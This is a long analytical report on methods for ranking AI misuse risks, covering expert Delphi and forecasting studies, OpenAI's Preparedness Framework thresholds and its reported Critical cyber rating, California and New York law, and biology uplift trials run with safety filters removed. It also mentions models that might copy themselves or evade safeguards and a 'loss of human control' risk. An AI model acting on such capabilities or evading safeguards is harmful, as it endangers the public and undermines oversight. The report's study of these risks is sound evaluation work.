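The committee therefore gave ease a lot of weight, as Caldwell's rule does. But it also described the obstacles to each capability and the developments that might remove them. This makes the framework more useful for judging AI, because an evaluator can check whether a new model removes one of those obstacles.

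The National Academies used the framework again in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which examined AI models built for biological research. The report found that, as of early 2025, these models could help design simple biological molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that physical laboratory work remained an obstacle.

In the same year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index that rates individual AI tools for biology. According to Zakaria's slides *Global Risk Index* (2026), the team began with 1,131 tools in eight categories and narrowed them down to 57. The team assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined these into one score. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were rated red (high concern)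 and 15 amber (needing case-by-case follow-up).

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that 23 percent of the top biological tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5 percent of those are open source. These percentages match 13 of 57 tools and eight of those 13, so they probably come from the Index. The 23 percent does not apply to all biological AI tools, because the team had selected the 57 from a much longer list.

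If eight of the red tools are open source, their developers cannot recall them, so the ratings can be more useful for guiding future releases. The ratings also don't measure added risk. An evaluator would need separate estimates of attempts, success and severity to calculate expected harm.

RAND says existing assessments of this kind are mostly static, and it is building an observatory to update its ratings as new tools appear. A language model will screen the tools first, and experts will review those it flags. The updates address the age of the ratings, a serious weakness of the 2019 workshop, but don't supply the missing numbers.

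### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study that did ask for probabilities. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks in three rounds. They rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

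For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five severity bands according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. The bands covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Band | People killed or hurt | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
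| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5 percent for "dangerous capabilities", which covers mass harm from abilities such as deception or weapons development, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks", which covers only deliberate misuse, was second at 21.0 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, about 17 to 26 percent and 15 to 28 percent, overlap almost completely, so these estimates are not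 grounds for ranking one above the other.

Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the 18 figures as separate chances of disaster, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, would fall under both of the top two categories. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely, but that calculation doesn't apply to overlapping categories.

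### What the top band hides

The top band includes any loss above $100 billion and any event that kills more than a million people. At $5 million per death, the figure used earlier, a million deaths come to $5 trillion, or 50 times the financial threshold. Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and another has a 15 percent chance of killing a million people. The first ranks higher by chance of catastrophe, but its expected harm is $20 billion, compared with $750 billion for the second.

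Experts who could imagine several kinds of harm from a risk had to choose the most severe band that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the survey data. This favours broad risks, which can reach the top band in many ways. Inequality and unemployment, for example, could reach it through financial losses alone. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have focused on harms that were easy to quantify and that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

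The bands also leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the top of the "severe" band at $10 billion. About 16 percent of capability C's expected harm comes from events in this gap, and 63 percent from events above it.

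It is also unclear whether an expert should judge the worst single event or the total over five years. The pilot's annual figures suggest the total. Small frauds that together cost $20 billion a year would then be a catastrophe, even if no single fraud came close to being one. Capability A's largest fraud in an ordinary year costs a few million dollars at most, but with AI its frauds total about $11 billion over five years, which again falls in the gap.

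Saeri and colleagues also rank the risks by mean severity, with the bands numbered 1 to 5. This has the same problem as multiplying scores in a matrix. If experts put all their points for one risk on band 3, and split their points for another evenly between bands 1 and 5, both risks have a mean of 3. But the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. In the study, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between AI developers all have a mean of 3.49, although the experts gave competition a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6 percent) than the other two.

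The experts also imagined that governments and companies adopted "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | No new measures | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition between developers has the lowest starting figure of the four, but safeguards reduce it by about as much as they reduce the highest. This comparison is closer to what an evaluator needs because it estimates how much risk safeguards would remove. It is still rough because the study did not specify the safeguards, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

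The wording of the question also affected the order. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their three top concerns, but twentieth by mean severity. Some of this difference may reflect who answered, because every expert could choose any risk as a top concern.

### Probabilities for a single event

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

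In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the chance at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts complete a difficult piece of laboratory work. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies made it harder for users to bypass their models' restrictions and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. The specialists thus expected the two safeguards together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

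These figures can be used in the formula for expected harm, unlike a rank or a colour. If the annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year. At $5 million per death, 1,200 deaths amount to $6 billion, eight times the expected harm AI adds through capability A or B.

The true figure could be much higher, because the question sets only a minimum death toll, which an epidemic could far exceed. If the death toll followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, capped at the world's population, the mean would be about 780,000 deaths, and the increase would add more than 9,000 expected deaths a year. A panel could provide some of the missing information by also estimating the chance of exceeding 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths.

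However, an evaluator can't attribute the whole increase to one capability. An AI system that matched top virologists on a test would probably have other new abilities too, and people might be using it in ways that nobody does today. The forecasters may have accounted for all of this in their higher figure. Restricting one capability might therefore reduce the risk by less than the difference between the two forecasts.

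The two studies' estimates also seem far apart. An annual chance of 1.5 percent amounts to about 7 percent over five years, and 0.3 percent to about 1.5 percent, compared with 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks in the Delphi study. Much of the gap may come from differences in the questions, because the Delphi category includes cyberattacks and purely financial disasters. Some may also arise because Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If four experts say 1 percent and a fifth says 90 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is about 19 percent. Using the mean gives proper weight to a minority who may be right, but it also lets a few careless answers determine the result.

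### Plausibility, performance and observed use

An expert who calls a misuse likely may mean that it worked once in a test, that it works better than the alternatives, or that criminals already do it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates these claims into three stages for a given AI system and malicious use.

| Stage | Question | Main methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
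| Plausibility | Can X do Y at all? | Red-teaming by people or AI models | A failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach |
| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost models | Results may not carry over to real attacks |
| Observed use | Do people use X for Y? | Monitoring by AI companies, journalism, incident databases | Attackers hide what they do |

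Their example of the gap between the first two stages is an exercise in which students used chatbots to find information relevant to causing a pandemic. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers and the media, but it did not compare chatbots with a search engine. It therefore gave evidence of plausibility but did not prove uplift, which is a question for the second stage. A second-stage study would also test whether the system is reliable, cheap and easy to use, because an attacker has little reason to adopt a tool that works no better than the old one.

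For the third stage, Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what people use the system for, who they are and how often they use it that way. Predictions made before release can be wrong on all three. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US officials in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

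The framework produces no probabilities and gives little information about severity, but it can make a panel's judgements easier to check. The chair could ask each member what stage their evidence has reached and what result would change their estimate. Two experts who disagree about fraud may find that one is thinking of a successful demonstration and the other of police records.

The stages are less helpful for very rare attacks. If AI-assisted attackers succeed only once in 22 years, as with capability C, an evaluator can learn almost nothing from an absence of observed successes. Failed attempts and early preparations might be more common, but attackers have good reason to hide them. Evaluators therefore have to base their estimates for such attacks mostly on the first two stages, and a panel that waited for observed use before raising its rating would respond too late.

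### How accurate are the panels?

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study badly underestimated how soon AI would reach a capability that they considered dangerous. They thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. When the institute and its partner SecureBio tested this, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025.

Another panel made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The panel included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median predictions for the share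 of novices who would complete all three tasks. The last column is the ratio between the two medians.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. But the virologists' two medians imply the smallest proportional uplift, which was nearer to the result, so which group was most accurate depends on the measure. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The trial also had only 153 novices, so only about five succeeded in one arm of the trial and four in the other. Even so, chance would rarely produce so few successes with AI if the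 true rate were 16 percent, let alone 27.

The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would pass tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Both studies are evidence about performance, in Goldstein and Sastry's terms, and a strong result on a written test did not imply a strong result in the laboratory. An evaluator who corrected every panel's estimates in the same direction would make some of them worse. The trial provides no evidence about models released since mid-2025 or about experts who use AI.

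Learning the result changed the forecasters' estimates of the risk only slightly. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Both accidents and attacks counted if they caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the risk only roughly doubled. They apparently believed that much of the difficulty lay outside the laboratory tasks, or that many outbreaks would not involve novices.

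The forecasters also agreed more closely in the second survey, after seeing the result and one another's predictions. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. An evaluator who saw only the median would have missed this disagreement, and the ranking of a biological capability could depend on which end of the range is right. As in RAND's workshops, closer agreement makes a ranking more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

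Panels are most useful when their members can explain what obstacles an attacker faces, or when a quick comparison of very different harms can show which ones deserve a proper study. Their numerical estimates are also useful, for example as inputs to cyber risk models, but experts who know a danger well may estimate its probability poorly. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues.

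Nobody can check the most important forecasts directly. Suppose one panel puts the annual chance of a major epidemic at 0.3 percent and another at 1.5 percent. It would take about 190 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first panel by ten to one. Evaluators can instead score the same people on questions that resolve within months, as Parry and colleagues did. The 15 most accurate forecasters on 12 such questions initially put the outbreak risk at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel. That gap is much smaller than the 200-fold range of opinion, and skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting an epidemic.

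## Selection rules in developers' frameworks and in law

AI developers have to decide what to test for long before experts agree on the chance of an epidemic. In their safety frameworks, they pick a few kinds of misuse to measure at every major release and deal with the rest by other means. Lawmakers do something similar when they define catastrophic risk in a statute by a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Both rankings are crude because they only separate the risks that qualify from those that don't.

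### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 2025, contains an explicit selection rule. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
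- **Net new:** Without the most advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

A capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, so extreme severity can't make up for failing another criterion. The 2019 workshop on AI crime used a similar scoring rule, because the smaller of two sums set the level of concern. But the workshop's rule ranked difficult attacks lower, whereas OpenAI requires only a plausible path, so a very difficult attack can qualify.

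Three categories currently meet OpenAI's selection criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which concerns faster AI research rather than misuse. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help with known threats, while Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI therefore ranks this kind of expert uplift above novice uplift.

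The three invented capabilities show how the severity criterion works if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Capability A's frauds never come near that amount. With AI, one of B's intrusions exceeds it about once in 170,000 years, and one of C's attacks does so about once in 7,500 years. C would therefore be the most likely to qualify, although A and B each add more than twice as much expected harm as C if C's tail exponent is 1.1. The criterion still has some justification, because events above $200 billion account for 59 percent of C's expected harm.

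OpenAI does not say whether the harm must come from a single event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime. If separate attacks count together, a 40 percent rise in ordinary cybercrime would add $200 billion a year and qualify as severe. OpenAI may intend this, since the dangers it associates with its High cyber threshold include a larger volume of existing attacks. A developer that counted only single events could ignore the same rise.

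### What the criteria leave out

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It continued to prohibit using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigate covert influence operations.

Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the revision for its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including a former OpenAI employee, were concerned. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

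OpenAI also demoted nuclear and radiological weapons, moving them to its "research categories", which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. It gave reasons unrelated to severity: the necessary expertise is classified, attackers face large physical barriers, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

There is a practical case for requiring a risk to be measurable, since a threshold that nobody can test can't reliably trigger a safeguard. But the requirement favours dangers that are easy to test, so an evaluator should not read the list of tracked categories as a list of the worst misuses. OpenAI says it continues to research nuclear risks and to block dangerous requests about weapons.

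The "net new" criterion excludes fewer harms than its name suggests. Fraud is not new, but fraud at ten times the scale or a tenth of the cost could count as net new. Common harms are more likely to be excluded because they aren't severe enough, or because people can detect and limit them in time.

The fixed comparison with 2021 guards against the gradual build-up of risk described earlier, in which each new model looks harmless beside the last. However, OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. The baseline is fixed when OpenAI chooses what to track, but may move with competitors when it decides how strong its safeguards should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier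 Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

### Thresholds on capability and on added harm

Developers also disagree about what should trigger a safeguard. The table summarises three companies' cyber thresholds, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared in July 2026.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | Trigger | Baseline stated in the threshold |
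|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Capability | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Capability | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm | No generative AI |
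| Anthropic | None | None | None |

In its previous policy, Anthropic said that cyber capabilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 version without settling either question, though it still tests its models for cyber capabilities.

A model can pass a capability threshold without passing one based on harm. Suppose a model can automate entire network intrusions, but criminal gangs already steal as much as they can launder. The model would meet OpenAI's High threshold but add little harm. A cheap model that only helped thousands of gangs write better messages could add a lot of harm without meeting that threshold.

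Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a developer can test a model before release without knowing anything about attackers. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, a developer must also estimate how many people would use the model for attacks, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The threshold also gives no figure for "severe scale", so two analysts with the same estimate could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

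Because of these differences, if models from OpenAI and Anthropic did equally well on the same cyber tests, OpenAI could have to add safeguards under its framework while Anthropic had no corresponding written commitment. Anthropic might still restrict its model. But an outsider who ranked the two models by the companies' formal responses would be comparing the companies' policies rather than how dangerous the models are.

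OpenAI is also inconsistent about baselines. Its High threshold for biology requires meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which suggests an experiment with a control group. The cyber thresholds themselves include no baseline, so a strong test score may be enough to meet them. A strict comparison with 2021 is hard to run now because the control group would have to avoid AI-written answers in ordinary web searches.

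### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI first applied its top cyber rating, Critical, in 2026. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra had. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

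As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. Specialists then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

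All of this is evidence about capability. OpenAI did not estimate how many attackers would use Astra or how much damage they would do, and its rule did not require such estimates. Applying the rule still required judgement, because one way to meet the Critical threshold is to succeed against "many" hardened critical systems, and the examples OpenAI described involve only browsers and an operating system.

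OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In November 2026 it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, but set different release conditions. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received the model at first.

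Critical is also the top rating, so models that exceed its threshold by different amounts all receive it. GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3 percent and Astra 32 percent on a test of finding flaws in websites, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A much more capable successor would receive the same rating as both, just as a risk matrix puts every event above 1,000 deaths in one band.

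OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite as already in progress.

The April 2025 version nevertheless appears to have remained in use. The September announcement about Astra repeated that version's two conditions for Critical and linked to the post that introduced the version. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, still covered the same three tracked categories.

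In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Under the framework, it was to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development, then described the new safeguards in separate announcements. But outsiders had no detailed Critical standard, published in advance, to judge them by.

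### Harm lines in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set a much lower bar for severity than OpenAI does. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is more than 100 times higher. California counts damage only if it comes from a single incident.

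Each threshold also implies a value for human life by pairing a number of victims with a dollar amount of damage. If 50 victims are as bad as $1 billion in damage, each victim counts for $20 million. If a few thousand victims are as bad as a few hundred billion dollars, as in OpenAI's definition, each counts for about $100 million. Both figures are well above the $5 million that DHS used as an illustration. Anyone who uses these thresholds to compare fraud with weapons attacks is applying an exchange rate between lives and dollars, even if lawmakers and developers did not intend one.

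A fixed line counts all events above it equally, however large they are. With AI, one of B's intrusions costs more than $1 billion about once in 60 years, and one of C's attacks does so about once in 22 years. These events cost an average of $3 billion for B and $11 billion for C, so C causes about ten times as much expected harm above the line. Counting only how often each crosses the line makes C look less than three times as bad as B. If C's exponent were 1.02, C would cause more than 40 times as much expected harm above the line as B, but the number of crossings would not change.

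The casualty and damage figures also set no minimum probability. An evaluator may know that an attack could injure 51 people without knowing whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. Evaluators can use the figures to choose which scenarios to assess, but they need probabilities to rank those scenarios.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to explain how it complies with California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four "systemic" risks:

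- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- harmful manipulation, such as election interference;
- loss of human control over a model.

Manipulation therefore returned to OpenAI's formal risk assessment a year after the company dropped persuasion from its framework. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it says its approach is still exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing a model beforehand.

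OpenAI uses the legal line of 50 deaths or $1 billion in this document, but its upper two tiers for cyber and biological capabilities closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The capability thresholds are therefore almost unchanged, even though the severity line for economic damage is more than 100 times lower. This may be reasonable if the same abilities enable both moderate and extreme attacks, but it suggests that OpenAI did not calculate its thresholds from either line. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

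The law relies heavily on what developers write. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A developer could reduce its legal exposure by promising less, or by using words that are hard to test, such as "appropriate".

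### Deriving a threshold from a tolerable level of risk

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed connecting risk thresholds to capability thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which follows their approach, they recommend measuring misuse risk as expected harm. A developer first sets a risk threshold, the most harm it is prepared to accept. It then uses risk models to work out what level of capability would produce that much harm, and sets its capability threshold accordingly. The calculation informs the capability threshold but isn't used to decide whether to release a particular model.

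Suppose a developer will accept at most $0.5 billion a year of added expected harm from capability B, which causes $1.5 billion a year without AI. The developer can therefore accept up to a third more successful intrusions. If specialists think a model that scores 40 percent on some cyber test would cause that increase, the capability threshold should be no higher than 40 percent, and preferably lower to leave a margin. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the tolerance, the baseline or the link between the test and real attacks.

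A heavy tail makes the result less certain. With the same tolerance for capability C, the developer could accept a model that made successful attacks four times as common if the tail exponent is 1.1, but only about 1.65 times as common if it is 1.02. Since nobody can determine C's exponent from past attacks, the developer would have to choose a cautious figure or a wide safety margin. This is a good reason to base day-to-day decisions on capability thresholds, which developers can test, and to use estimates of harm to set the thresholds.

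Few developers publish enough to show that they have done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
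|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. Risk modelling should explain how a capability leads to harm and why the planned safeguards keep that harm within the stated tolerance. Unless a company provides both a risk model and a tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether its threshold is too high, too low or chosen for convenience.

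The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company may have detailed internal models that it doesn't publish, or may fail to keep an impressive promise. The reviewers judged whether commitments were present without assessing their quality, and they acknowledge that their scoring was subjective. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's, have since changed. The low scores are still partly a matter of choice, because the best-practice column shows that at least one company had already made each of the stronger commitments.

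### Do severity screens neglect common harms?

Common crimes can do enormous damage in total without any one of them reaching a threshold for single events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites FBI figures for 2024 of $16.6 billion in losses across 859,532 complaints, an average of about $19,000 per complaint. An AI system that raised those losses by a tenth would add $1.66 billion a year. That exceeds California's threshold for a single incident, but it would not count as a catastrophe because the losses would be spread over thousands of victims.

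OpenAI replies that its other safety measures cover many harms below its severity threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A good argument for this division is that small crimes happen often, so a developer can detect the first cases, close accounts and improve its filters before most of the damage occurs. The same correction would come too late after a single attack that kills thousands of people.

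A tracked category requires tests at each covered release, written reports and a commitment to withhold the model until the safeguards are adequate. The developer's other policies, such as a ban on fraud in the terms of use, don't require these steps. If the developer finds that a new model would greatly increase ordinary fraud, its selection rule may not require it to delay the release.

The reply also depends on how well the other policies work. If monitoring prevented four-fifths of the fraud that AI adds through capability A, $0.15 billion a year would remain, less than half of what AI adds through C. If monitoring prevented only a third, $0.5 billion would remain, and A would still rank above C by expected harm. A developer that wants to show its priorities are right should therefore publish estimates of the harm that remains under both sets of policies.

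The defence mostly fails for open weights, because the developer can't watch for fraud or close accounts. Before an open release, the developer should both test for catastrophic harms and add up the common ones.

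## Experiments on how much AI helps an attacker

A developer can check most capability thresholds by testing the model alone. To find out whether the model makes misuse easier, researchers have to give it to people and see what they manage to do.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers choose a task, define success in advance and assign volunteers at random to two groups. Both groups may search the internet, but only one may use AI. The difference between their success rates is the estimated uplift.

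Each of these choices prevents a particular error. If volunteers picked their own group, those who picked AI might already be more skilled or more determined. If the control group had no internet, the measured benefit of AI would include access to facts that anybody can look up online. If researchers chose the outcome after the experiment, they could pick whichever one gave the most striking result. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

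A trial like this measures only success uplift. Participants attempt the task because the researchers ask them to, so the trial can't show whether AI would lead more people to try. It also can't show severity uplift, because it counts every success the same. It is therefore evidence about ease for someone who has already decided to act.

The early trials mostly dealt with plans on paper. In a 2024 study for RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to report a controlled trial with people as of mid-2025. In that trial, groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring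 a biological weapon, and one group had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues say in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Results from groups this small can vary a lot by chance. Suppose nine people without AI score 25 percent on average, nine people with AI score 47.5 percent, and the standard deviation in each group is 20 points. The ratio is 1.9, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.4. A developer that treats a doubling as a warning sign can't tell from the ratio alone whether its model has reached that point, so it should always publish the interval too.

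### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the trial whose result most forecasters in the earlier study had misjudged. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

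The preset outcome was completing the three core tasks. Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need around 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

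After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with an 86 percent probability that AI helps at least a little. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes AI reducing successes by a quarter, having no effect, and more than doubling them.

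That range is wide enough to change a ranking. Suppose it applied to capability C, the rare attack in the earlier examples, with a tail exponent of 1.02. At an uplift of 1.42, C would add $0.32 billion of expected harm a year and rank below capabilities A and B, which add $0.75 billion each. At 2.62, it would add $1.24 billion and rank first.

Multiplying the estimate for one task across a whole project can overstate the uplift. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.9, but the same model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32. The gain differed between tasks, and the same able people probably tended to succeed at several of them, with or without AI.

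The trial is more informative about partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In one task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might use that head start to finish a project or make more attempts. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work.

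### Knowing and doing

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in tasks done on a computer. Ten novices without a scientific background answered written biology questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 with programming experience did longer computing tasks. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times the rate without it. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI.

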